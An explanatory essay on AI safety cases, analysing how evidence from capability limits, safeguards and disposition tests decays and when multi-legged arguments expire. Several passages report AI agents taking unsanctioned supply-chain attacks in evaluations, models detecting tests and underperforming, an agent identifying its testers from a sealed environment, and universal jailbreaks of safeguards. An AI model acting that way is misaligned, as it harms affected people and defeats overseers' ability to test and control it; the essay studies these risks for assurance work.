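# Does a Multi-Legged AI Safety Argument Expire with Its Fastest-Decaying Leg?

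## What are the legs of an AI safety argument, and how long does the evidence for each last?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where assurance had once meant following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. A safety case makes the company do that thinking, because it has to state what "safe enough" means, argue that the system meets that standard, and produce the evidence. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount this history and propose using safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They presume that a system is unsafe until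 its developer has argued otherwise. They also note the long-standing complaint that safety cases can give false assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

A safety case describes an AI system at a certain date, and AI systems soon change. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example case in which the developer leaves a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or split a task into steps), plus some room for extra training. Once progress has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) ties each case to a "deployment window", a period of operation that the developer can extend only after a reassessment.

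Both schemes set a single time limit for the whole argument. But a developer may rely on several kinds of evidence, which go out of date at different rates. Whether the whole argument expires as soon as one kind does depends on how the argument combines them.

### Legs, confidence and expiry

British engineers were combining different kinds of evidence long before anyone applied the idea to AI. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the difficult question was how rarely the Primary Protection System's software would fail when needed. The safety case drew on both the quality of the process that had produced the software and direct examination of the finished product. Defence Standard 00-55, the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for safety-critical software, combined a logical proof with a statistical claim from testing. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) describe both cases in *On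 the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. They observed that engineers had relied on such "multi-legged" arguments for years without a formal theory of how much the extra leg helped, and they tentatively began to develop one.

A leg, in their account, is some evidence together with the assumptions that make it bear on the claim. Suppose engineers put 4,603 test demands to a protection system and it handles every one. This supports, with 99% confidence, the claim that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands. Confidence is the probability an assessor gives to the claim; doubt is one minus that, here 1%. The figure presupposes, however, that the test demands resemble those of real operation. Let *p* be the assessor's confidence in that assumption, and *a* the doubt that would remain if the assumption were certainly true. Then

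doubt ≤ *a* × *p* + (1 − *p*)

on the cautious convention that a claim resting on a false assumption is itself false. With *p* at 99%, the doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Further tests of the same kind shrink *a* but leave *p* where it was, so they soon stop helping.

Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula can account for the passage of time, though they were not writing about it. The 4,603 test results stay the same, but *p* can fall, either because the plant now runs differently or only because nobody has checked it lately. If *p* falls from 99% to 90%, the doubt rises to almost 11%.

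A leg lapses when it no longer gives the support an assessor credited it with. The whole argument expires when confidence in it falls below the required confidence, the level needed to justify continued use. A leg can lapse without the argument expiring. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, the proof leg claims that the software contains no faults of a certain type, but testing then reveals a failure of that type, so the proof leg lapses. The testing leg may still support the claim alone, because 6,635 failure-free demands alongside the one failure are enough for the same one-in-a-thousand claim at 99% confidence.

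The effect of a lapsed leg depends on the form of the argument. A conjunctive argument holds only while every leg holds. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon and that, because the model is good at finding flaws in software, a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. If either leg fails, nothing prevents one of the two harms. A redundant argument holds while at least one leg holds. For example, the developer might argue that the model cannot help make the weapon and that, even if it could, a filter would block the request. Clymer and colleagues find both forms in an early safety standard from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On their reading, a system is probably safe if it cannot copy itself across the internet unaided, or if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure and the developer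 monitors it well. This argument is redundant because either option is enough, though the second option is itself conjunctive because it requires both security and monitoring.

Philosophers of argument have a similar pair of terms, "linked" and "convergent" support. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, argues that the difference depends on how reasons actually support a claim, regardless of what the arguer intended or the text implies, and that for some arguments there may be no fact of the matter. He also thinks it futile to define linked support by what happens when one premise fails, since the assessor would have to evaluate the argument before classifying it. "Conjunctive" and "redundant" are narrower terms defined in just this way. A developer's list of three reassuring facts doesn't show whether two would be enough, so the assessor has to evaluate the argument before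 calling it conjunctive or redundant.

### Three reasons to expect no harm

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. They illustrate the first three with reasons a robber might not steal a diamond, where the robber stands for the AI system and the theft for the catastrophe. He might be an infant who cannot walk (inability), he might be in jail (control), or he might be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). The fourth kind is deference, in which a credible AI adviser vouches for the system. Deference presupposes that the adviser is trustworthy, and Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need it only when systems have become too complex for people to assess.

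A capability-limit leg is evidence that the system is unable to cause the harm. A red team (testers who play the adversary) lists ways the system could cause the harm, designs safer "proxy tasks" that anyone using those methods would have to master, and shows that the system fails these tasks even after being trained to succeed. A safeguard leg is evidence that measures around the system, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitors, and isolation from the outside world, would prevent the harm even if the system were able to cause it. Here the red team looks for ways past the measures, assuming that some users, or the AI itself, are trying their best to do damage. A disposition leg is evidence that the system would not try to cause the harm, and it comes from observing the system's behavior across many situations.

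In all of these arguments, Clymer and colleagues include premises that must stay true over time. The system must continue to fail the proxy tasks throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or people modify it, and it must continue to behave as it did in testing. A test result cannot establish either premise, because the test ends before deployment begins.

The relative importance of the legs has also been shifting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in August 2024 that existing models lacked the abilities needed for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough. It added that other kinds of argument and evidence might be necessary for much more capable models. Clymer and colleagues also expected developers to rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness.

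### How a leg lapses

A leg can lapse because its evidence gets old, even if nobody has found a fault or changed the system. The tests reflect the tools and techniques of the month in which someone ran them. In this case the assessor's *p* falls slowly, and there is no particular day on which the leg lapses.

Evidence can also lapse because the developer replaces the model, retrains it, or puts it to a new use, such as letting a former chatbot run code on a company's servers. The old evidence may still be sound, but it is about the earlier model or use.

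Finally, someone may refute the leg. For example, an evaluator might get the model to do something it supposedly could not do, find a way past the filter, or catch the model behaving in a way that the disposition evidence had ruled out.

Out-of-date evidence does not make a claim false; only refutation shows that something was wrong. A model that failed a test in January most likely still fails it in December, but the assessor has less reason to be sure. Confidence should therefore fall towards what it would have been without the leg, which may be well above zero. However, developers and regulators have to act on what they can justify, and they cannot justify anything with a lapsed leg alone, so a cautious assessor gives it no credit until somebody renews it.

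### Capability limits

A model's underlying limits do not change while its weights stay the same. But the skill and money people can bring to elicitation, the evaluators' term for getting work out of a model, do change. A failed task shows only that the model failed under the conditions of the test.

One such condition is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model may read and write. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports tests of models on the same cyber tasks with different token budgets. It estimates an "80% time horizon" at each budget. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours at 50 million. In another exercise, a simulated network attack that would take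 a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped below that budget would have wrongly concluded that no model could complete the attack.

This means the leg can weaken without any new discovery. AISI notes that as the price per token falls, budgets that were once prohibitive become accessible. The low-budget test then covers less and less of what an ordinary user can do. Extra computation does not help everywhere, though. On HealthBench, a test of AI systems in healthcare, every model levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 paper on the same problem, points out that weak gains from added computation can mean either that the model has reached a real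 limit or that the evaluators used the computation badly.

A better scaffold, meaning the instructions and tools a model is given, can also improve its performance. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two weeks of concentrated work on the scaffold for one leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed, so the effects of better scaffolds and cheaper computation compound.

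Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of material, can also undo a model's limits. An outsider can do it if the developer sells access to it or has released the weights. How long a limit lasts depends greatly on how it was created. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that existing methods, which train a finished model to hold back, have struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The researchers instead removed text about dual-use biology from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. Keeping knowledge out of a model therefore seems to last longer than training the model to withhold it, though perhaps not in every kind of model. In October 2026 AISI found data filtering effective in open-weight models of proteins but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

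Releasing a successor model does not weaken the evidence about its predecessor, but that evidence does not cover the successor, which is a different system. The pace of successors determines how soon a developer who keeps its product current will need new evidence, and how inaccurate the old results would be if applied to the new model. AISI estimates, from measurements at 2.5 million tokens per task, that the cyber time horizons of frontier models have doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before its mid-2026 analysis, AISI found the trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The gain from one model to the next can be large. At the hardest level of AISI's cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time.

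Doubling every 4.7 months means growing about sixfold in a year. The larger token budget made about the same difference for the single model above. The two quantities are not strictly comparable, but their similar size suggests that a developer who tests with too small a budget may have used up a year's margin before deployment.

### Safeguards

Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them. The most important result is a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that works across a range of forbidden requests instead of one. By December 2025 AISI had found one for every system it had tested, but safeguards were improving fast. Of two systems released six months apart, the earlier took 10 minutes of expert effort to bypass and the later took more than 7 hours. Both attacks targeted biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas.

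Newer results look better for the best systems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It found no general bypass below an estimated cost of $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to bypass, and costs across the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. These results do not overturn AISI's record, because an attacker with more money or patience might still find a bypass, and they apply only to the attacks FAR.AI ran that month.

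Both sets of figures measure the effort needed to break a safeguard on the day of the test. Converting that into a lifetime in months would also require knowing how much effort attackers put in each month. That effort causes the gradual part of the decay. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively try harder to get past a safeguard during deployment than the evaluators did beforehand, so it can look steadily worse even if the developer changes nothing.

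The lapse is usually sudden. A filter works until somebody finds a way past it, and if that person publishes the method, the filter stops working against everyone at about the same time. A new technique can also defeat many systems at once. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates general bypasses against the best-defended systems. Theft of the weights would be worse, since the thief could run the model without any safeguards.

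However, a safeguard is the easiest leg to repair. A developer that hosts its own model can find and close a bypass, perhaps within days, and the safeguard can support the argument again once somebody has tested the fix. If the developer has released the weights, though, AISI observes that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any monitor, and that nobody can patch their copies afterwards.

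A new model does not inherit its predecessor's protection either. AISI found almost no relation between models' scores on a standard science test and their resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation). Resistance depended on how much effort the developer had put into the defences.

### Dispositions

Evidence about a model's disposition consists of how it behaved in tests. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways in which its later behaviour could differ. A model may drift when it runs for much longer than any test did. In deployment, it may have options that the test environment lacked, or receive requests that nobody can check as reliably as the test questions. A model with hidden aims might behave well until it sees a good opportunity to do otherwise. And because a deployed system receives far more inputs than a tested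 one, it may encounter rare inputs that set off bad behaviour and that no evaluator sampled.

Safety evidence lapses most directly when the model is updated. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people later install. Anyone who had relied on the earlier models' results to judge the new model would have underestimated this risk.

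A single event can also invalidate a disposition leg. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October 2026, the institute published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. If a leg claims that the model never acts outside its instructions, one such case refutes it, however many clean runs came before, just as one failure invalidated the proof leg in Bloomfield and Littlewood's example. A claim that the model acts outside its instructions in fewer than one run in ten thousand might survive.

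AISI's trends report cites research showing that models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and AISI's own experiments confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when instructed to. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of any model doing so spontaneously. In April 2026, it described an agent that worked out, from inside a sealed test environment, which organisation was running the test and who one of the operators was. If a model behaved well because it knew it was being watched, the evidence was weak when the evaluators collected it rather than decaying afterwards, though the assessor learns this only later. The discount then applies to the whole period since the test. It may also apply to the capability results, since a model that spots the test could hide what it can do.

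Some decay in dispositions is gradual and visible. Clymer and colleagues recommend widening a deployment in stages, so that a rising rate of isolated lapses can be seen while they are still too rare to coincide. They do not think this works when many copies of a system begin misbehaving together, which could happen without warning signs. Of the three kinds of evidence, this one has the least measurement behind it. AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra compares one model with others and does not show how an unchanged model behaves over months of use.

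### Whether the legs can be ranked

The evidence does not support a general rule that safeguards expire first, capability limits next and dispositions last. That order seems plausible because filters break in hours and character sounds lasting.

Each leg can decay gradually or suddenly. A capability limit erodes slowly as computation gets cheaper and scaffolds improve, but a new model can replace the one tested in a day. Attackers' effort against a safeguard builds up until one of them gets through. A model's conduct may drift gradually or fail suddenly. The available measurements also don't give a monthly rate of lapse for any leg. Capability is measured in hours of human work, safeguards in an attacker's hours or dollars, and dispositions in the frequency of misconduct in simulations, and these units can't be converted into one another.

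The order also changes with the case. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A capability-limit leg might last for years for a model that weak, but two weeks of scaffolding work could end it for a model just under a danger threshold. A safeguard on a hosted model may work for most of the year if a team repairs it quickly, while the same safeguard on open weights is close to worthless on the day of release. The supposed long life of disposition evidence depends on nobody updating the model, which is a doubtful assumption when companies release new models every few months. Most of the order seems to depend on how far the system is below the dangerous level of ability, who has access to its weights, and how often the developer changes it.

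### A running example

Working out how the legs combine over time requires numbers. The ones below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and their order is also an assumption.

Suppose the evidence for a safeguard leg lasts 10 months on average, that for a capability-limit leg 20 months, and that for a disposition leg 40 months. Each leg starts at full confidence. In any month it runs the same risk of lapsing, however old it is, and a lapsed leg counts for nothing. Under these assumptions confidence decays exponentially: after *t* months, a leg with mean lifetime *m* has confidence

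*C*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If the required confidence is 90%, a leg standing alone reaches the limit when *t* = *m* × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 × *m*.

| Leg | Mean lifetime | Confidence after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Reaches 90% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 10 months | 74% | 55% | 30% | 1.05 months |
| Capability limit | 20 months | 86% | 74% | 55% | 2.1 months |
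| Disposition | 40 months | 93% | 86% | 74% | 4.2 months |

In the last column, evidence that lasts more than three years on average supports the claim at the required level for only about four months. This is because the mean lifetime is the average time until the evidence lapses, while the required confidence allows only a one-in-ten chance that it has already lapsed. As a rule of thumb, the chance of a lapse reaches 10% after a little over 10% of the mean lifetime. With a required confidence of 99%, the same legs would last about 3, 6 and 12 days.

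Two of the simplifications have opposite effects. Starting every leg at full confidence overstates how long it lasts, since no real leg starts there. A safeguard leg that started at 95% would reach 90% in about half a month instead of one. Assuming a constant monthly risk can understate how long a leg lasts, because it suits sudden lapses, such as a published bypass, better than slow erosion. Confidence in a capability limit with a wide margin would probably stay near its starting level for a good while and then fall quickly as the margin ran out. For such a leg, the exponential curve is too pessimistic early on and may be too generous later.

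## If every leg is needed, how soon does the argument expire?

Suppose a developer claims that a new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, that a filter stops people from using it for cyberattacks, and that the model would not sabotage its users' work on its own initiative. Each claim deals with a different harm and rests on one leg, so the model is safe enough only if all three legs hold. The legs have the same lifetimes as in the running example: 20 months for the capability limit, 10 for the safeguard and 40 for the disposition. The safeguard leg decays fastest and alone would fall to the required 90% after 1.05 months. The conjunctive argument falls to 90% in about 0.6 months, or 18 days.

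### Why the rates add

A leg that lasts *m* months on average runs a risk of 1/*m* of lapsing in each month. For the three legs these risks are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. If the legs lapse independently of one another, the probability that all three still hold is the product of the separate probabilities:

*C*(*t*) = e^(−0.1*t*) × e^(−0.05*t*) × e^(−0.025*t*) = e^(−0.175*t*)

The whole argument therefore behaves like a single leg with a monthly risk of 0.175 and a mean lifetime of 5.7 months. Confidence in it falls to 90% at *t* = ln(1/0.9) / 0.175, or about 0.6 months. After 1.05 months, the safeguard leg is at 90%, the other two are at about 95% and 97%, and confidence in the whole argument is about 83%.

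The argument can expire before anything has gone wrong. On day 18 there is still a 90% chance that no leg has lapsed, and the developer probably hasn't seen a broken filter or a failed test.

If any leg lapses and somebody notices, the argument ends that day. The safeguard leg is the most likely to lapse first, with a probability of 0.1/0.175, or 57%. The capability limit lapses first 29% of the time and the disposition leg 14%. A developer who watched only the fastest-decaying leg would therefore miss the first lapse 43% of the time.

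The argument expires after 0.6 months, which is the same 57% of the safeguard leg's 1.05 months, and this fraction doesn't depend on the required confidence. If an argument needed two equally short-lived legs, it would last half as long as either leg alone. If the other two legs here each lasted 200 months on average, the argument would expire after 0.96 months, close to the safeguard leg's 1.05. So "it expires with its fastest leg" is a fair approximation when one leg decays much faster than all the others combined.

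### When the legs do not lapse independently

The product is exact only if the lapse of one leg makes the lapse of another neither more nor less likely. Nobody can be sure of that, but two limits hold however the legs are related. The argument cannot hold unless its weakest leg holds, so confidence in the whole is never higher than confidence in that leg. At the other end, the chance that at least one leg has lapsed is greatest when no two ever lapse together, in which case it is the sum of the separate chances. Writing *c* for confidence in a leg and *d* for doubt,

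1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃) ≤ *C* ≤ the smallest of *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃

and if the left-hand side comes out negative, the lower limit is zero. For the running example the limits are as follows.

| Time | Highest possible (weakest leg) | Independent legs | Lowest possible (sum of doubts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 months | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 1.05 months | 90% | 83% | 82% |
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 53% |
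| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 15% |
| 12 months | 30% | 12% | 0% |

This argument therefore expires after 0.58 to 1.05 months, however its legs are related. The figure for independent legs, 0.60 months, is near the early end. When doubts are small, two independent legs rarely fail together (a 10% chance and a 5% chance make a 0.5% chance of both), so there is little overlap to subtract from the sum of the doubts. Assuming independence is close to assuming the worst for a conjunctive argument. Shared causes of failure do great damage when one leg is supposed to back up another, but if confidence in each leg stays the same, they can only lengthen the life of a conjunctive argument.

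The argument lasts the full 1.05 months only if the lapses are nested, meaning that whenever a stronger leg has lapsed, the weakest has lapsed too. The lapses would be nested if only a theft of the model's weights, after which the thief could retrain it, could undo its limits or its good conduct. The thief would also escape the filter, so any theft would end the safeguard leg too. Jailbreaks would end only the safeguard leg. The other two legs would then add no further doubt, because everything that could defeat them would already be part of the doubt about the safeguard.

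However, cheaper computation can extend a model's abilities without affecting the filter, and a model can misbehave in a way that no filter was designed to detect. One such event with a real chance of happening is enough to make the argument expire before its weakest leg reaches the limit. A leg that was beyond all doubt would not bring the expiry forward, but no evidence about an AI system is that strong.

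### Starting confidence

The fastest-decaying leg need not be the weakest one. The running example started every leg at 100%, which made the two coincide. A leg that starts at confidence *C*₀ reaches the required confidence *R* after

*t* = *m* × ln(*C*₀ / *R*)

months, so a poor start can matter more than a slow decay. Suppose that the capability-limit leg starts at 99%, after thorough testing, and loses 5% of its remaining confidence a month. It reaches 90% after 1.9 months. The disposition leg loses only 2.5% a month, but it starts at 92%, because researchers have fewer good ways to measure a model's dispositions. It reaches 90% after 0.9 months. The capability-limit leg decays twice as fast and lasts twice as long. It becomes the weaker of the two only after 2.9 months, by which time both are at about 85% and neither is any use alone.

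An argument that needs both of these legs starts at 91% if they are independent, and loses 7.5% a month. It expires in about five days.

Multiplying the legs together quickly shrinks the margin above the required 90%. If all three legs of the running example started at 99%, the argument would last 13 days instead of 18. If they started at 97%, it would last a little over two days. At 96% each, the argument would start at 88% and never justify using the system, even though each leg is well above 90%. A developer in that position would have to improve at least one leg before the choice of a review date mattered.

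If every leg is needed, the argument expires no later than when the first leg falls to the required confidence. That leg may be the slowest to decay.

### The weakest link or the sum of doubts

Some philosophers would reject the multiplication. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) adopts the "weakest link principle", under which the conclusion of a deductive argument is exactly as justified as its least justified premise. In a defeasible argument, where the conclusion is reasonable until new information overturns it, the strength of each inference also counts as a link.

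Pollock's case against multiplying probabilities begins with 100 independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is only 0.37, so on the probabilistic view nobody could be justified in drawing a conclusion from all of them. Yet an engineer building a bridge will happily use a hundred independent measurements to work out the size of a girder. Pollock concluded that deduction can lead people from justified beliefs to new justified beliefs only if support does not weaken as the number of premises grows.

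He also had a rule for the passage of time, which the running example uses. If a fact has probability *ρ* of staying true for one more unit of time, it has probability *ρ*^*t* of staying true for *t* units, and the reason for believing that it still holds weakens accordingly. For the safeguard leg, *ρ* is about 0.905 a month. Under his two rules together, an argument lasts exactly until its first leg reaches the limit, which here takes 1.05 months. This is the best philosophical support for saying that an argument expires with one of its legs.

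But the bridge is a poor model for a safety argument. A girder can be the right size even if several of the measurements are slightly off, since errors partly cancel and engineers add a margin. The developer's three claims about weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage lack this tolerance for error, because each covers a harm that the others don't. With 100 such legs, each independently 99% likely to hold, there is a 63% chance that at least one has failed. An assessor who reported 99% confidence in the whole argument would badly underestimate the chance of harm.

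Pollock might not have called that a refutation, because his degrees of justification run from zero to infinity and are not probabilities. They determine what a reasoner is entitled to believe. A required confidence of 90% instead expresses how much risk is tolerable, so the laws of probability apply to it, and Pollock's minimum is only the upper limit in the table above. Even in his theory, the minimum holds only while nobody has a counterargument. An objection too weak to defeat a conclusion still lowers its justification by the objection's own strength. An argument could therefore expire before its weakest leg in Pollock's theory too, once a critic produced a decent reason to think the system unsafe.

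The rival approach, Assurance 2.0, takes the lower limit as its answer. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed it as a method for building and judging safety cases. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for objections, and only then assign numbers. In earlier versions, they could multiply the confidence in each supporting claim or, more cautiously, add up the doubts about the claims and treat the total as the doubt about the conclusion.

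An assessor can add the doubts without knowing how the legs are related, which is the hardest thing to find out. The result never overstates confidence in the whole argument, and anyone can check the sum by hand. When a developer is deciding whether an argument is still good enough, underestimating confidence leads to an early review, while overestimating it leaves an unsafe system running.

But it gives very low confidence for large arguments. Confidence in Pollock's 100-premise argument is 99% by the weakest link, 37% by multiplication and zero by the sum of doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, object that both of their old formulas reduce confidence at every step up the argument, whatever the argument is, so confidence in the final claim is always very low. They no longer recommend either formula for general use. They now think the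 right calculation depends on why a claim has several supporting claims.

One of their replacements is for claims that cover separate hazards. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three supporting claims is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. Weighting each confidence figure by its share of the risk gives 90.5%, or 89.6% after a further 1% doubt about whether the division is complete. Multiplying the three figures would give 68%, and subtracting the total of the three doubts from 100% would give 65%.

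On that calculation, an argument can last longer than one of its legs, since the third claim is well below 90% and the average is still above it. A weighted average is appropriate when only one of the situations will arise and the weights are the chances of each. The average is then the probability that the argument covers the situation that arises. But a model on general release faces would-be bioterrorists, hackers and its own bad tendencies all at once, for as long as it is deployed. If the claim is that none of these will lead to disaster, every leg has to hold, and an average would hide a weak leg behind two strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the older formulas appropriate for some arguments, and give an example from AI.

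### Numbers for an AI capability argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that a model can't add much to the danger of cyberattacks. Evaluators can test the model only on known kinds of attack, so for kinds nobody has thought of, the template depends on spotting a new attack after release and withdrawing the system. Even a capability-limit leg can therefore contain a small conjunctive argument about safeguards.

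Barrett and colleagues worked through a hypothetical version of that part. The claim is that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on monitoring catching every such attack within one day, and on the developer revising the safety case within five days and shutting the system down within one more, with no delay between steps.

For illustration, they gave the three steps confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. The calculation also includes four assumptions, one linking each step to its evidence (for instance, that a rehearsed shutdown resembles a real one) and one linking the steps to the conclusion. Multiplying in the confidence in those assumptions lowered confidence in the seven-day claim to 20%. Adding up all the doubts instead gave a total above 100%, so that method put confidence at zero.

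Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven components are equally good, each must be at about 99.3%. The two formulas agree to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, because doubts this small hardly overlap. (Barrett and colleagues write that adding doubts is exact when the doubts are independent, but that is true of multiplying the confidences. Adding is exact when no two doubts can be true together.) They expected 99.3% to be extremely difficult to achieve for any component, given how little anyone understands about frontier systems, and the seven-day claim was one fragment of a much larger case. They also thought that 95% might well be too low for the most serious harms.

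They did not consider decay, but their fragment shows how the number of components shortens an argument's life. Suppose confidence in the whole argument starts at 95%, with each of its seven independent components at 99.3%, and each component loses 1% a month. One component alone would take almost ten months to fall to 90%, but the whole argument would fall to 90% in a little over three weeks. A developer that counts a capability-limit leg as one long-lived item may be overlooking a dozen assumptions inside it, each of which somebody has to keep checking.

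There are reasons to doubt such figures. Barrett and colleagues point out that adding any uncertain claim lowers the total, so a developer who spells out more assumptions gets a worse score than one who leaves them unstated. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by adjusting the result by hand, but that makes the result subjective. The steps also aren't fully independent, since the same team and budget may be behind all three. Barrett and colleagues also report interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. Several doubted that anyone could reduce a body of qualitative evidence to a single trustworthy figure.

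To make the inputs less arbitrary, Barrett and colleagues tried having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though they can still be wrong. They found the exercise useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument and seeing which doubts weaken it most. Uncertainty about the inputs affects the expiry dates more than the conclusions about expiry. The 18-day figure is too unreliable to plan around, but a conjunctive argument never outlasts the first of its legs to reach the limit, whatever numbers an assessor uses.

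A developer can also make the argument last longer by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the chance of damage above a stated sum is at most a stated percentage. The second is easier to be confident in, although a regulator may find it harder to accept. If making the weaker claim raised the seven-part argument's starting confidence from 95% to 99%, and confidence fell by the same amount each month, the argument would last about 1.4 months instead of 0.8.

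## If one leg would be enough, what remains when another lapses?

Suppose the harm is that a model secretly plants flaws in the software its users ask it to write. The developer argues that the model lacks the skill to plant a flaw that works, that monitors would catch the flaw before anyone ran the code, and that the model would not try. Any one of these claims, if true, prevents the harm. With the lifetimes from the running example, confidence in this redundant argument falls to 90% after about 13.2 months, compared with 18 days for an argument that needs every leg.

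### Why the doubts multiply

The argument fails only if all three legs have lapsed. If they lapse independently of one another, the chance of that is the product of the three doubts:

*C*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − e^(−0.1*t*)) × (1 − e^(−0.05*t*)) × (1 − e^(−0.025*t*))

After six months, the doubts about the three legs are 45%, 26% and 14%. They multiply to 1.6%, so confidence in the whole argument is still above 98%. At 13.2 months, confidence is 27% in the safeguard leg, 52% in the capability-limit leg and 72% in the disposition leg. An assessor would accept none of them alone, but the chance that all three have lapsed is one in ten, so confidence in the whole argument has only just fallen to the 90% limit. The disposition leg, the most durable, would have reached that limit by itself after 4.2 months, so the argument lasts more than three times as long as its best leg.

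Redundancy also compensates for legs that start out weak. Three independent legs at 60% each give 93.6% together, and at the running example's decay rates they would stay above 90% for about two months. Barrett and colleagues found that seven conjunctive components would each need about 99.3% to reach 95% overall, and suggested that several diverse sub-arguments for a single claim might do better. Two independent sub-arguments would need only 78% each to reach the same 95%.

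All of this depends on independence far more than the conjunctive result did. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two legs at 49% each. If the legs are independent, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence in the pair, but the true figure could be from 49%, if the legs hold in exactly the same circumstances, to 98%, if they never hold in the same ones. In general, confidence in a redundant argument is at least the confidence in its strongest leg and at most the sum of the confidences in its legs, up to 100%. The argument in the running example could therefore expire at any time between 4.2 and about 25 months. The same uncertainty about how the legs are related moved the expiry of the conjunctive argument by only a couple of weeks.

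### Which loss matters most

If the developer learns that one leg has lapsed but learns nothing about the other two, confidence depends on which leg lapsed and how old the argument is.

| Leg known to have lapsed | Confidence at 3 months | At 6 months | At 12 months | Argument reaches 90% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.4% | 91.8% | 13.2 months |
| Safeguard | 99.0% | 96.4% | 88.3% | 10.9 months |
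| Capability limit | 98.1% | 93.7% | 81.9% | 8.0 months |
| Disposition | 96.4% | 88.3% | 68.5% | 5.4 months |

The last column also shows how long the argument would have lasted if it had never included that leg. Leaving out the safeguard leg, which decays fastest, shortens the argument's life by 2.3 months, while leaving out the disposition leg shortens it by almost eight.

The legs that decay slowly matter most because each leg reduces the total doubt in proportion to the confidence that remains in it. At 13.2 months, the doubt about the safeguard is 73%, so including it only lowers the total doubt from 13.6% to 10%. The doubt about the disposition leg is 28%, so including it lowers the total from 35% to 10%. Doubling the disposition leg's mean lifetime would extend the argument by 4.8 months, compared with 2.8 months for the safeguard.

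Whether a lapse ends the argument depends on when it happens. If somebody breaks the filter in the third month, the developer can rely on the other two legs until 10.9 months have passed. If somebody breaks it in the twelfth month, the argument ends that day, because the other two legs have decayed too much to support it. The developer could also have lost the disposition leg in the third month and still relied on the other two, but not in the sixth.

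The leg that decays slowest may be the one that assessors trust least. Some decline to use disposition evidence at all. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) agrees with Balesni and colleagues, who in 2024 assumed that the AI was misaligned and explicitly declined to argue from its alignment. In the running example, that choice shortens the argument's life to 5.4 months, but no later discovery about the model's disposition can remove support that the developer was relying on.

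### Doubt about evidence and doubt about assumptions

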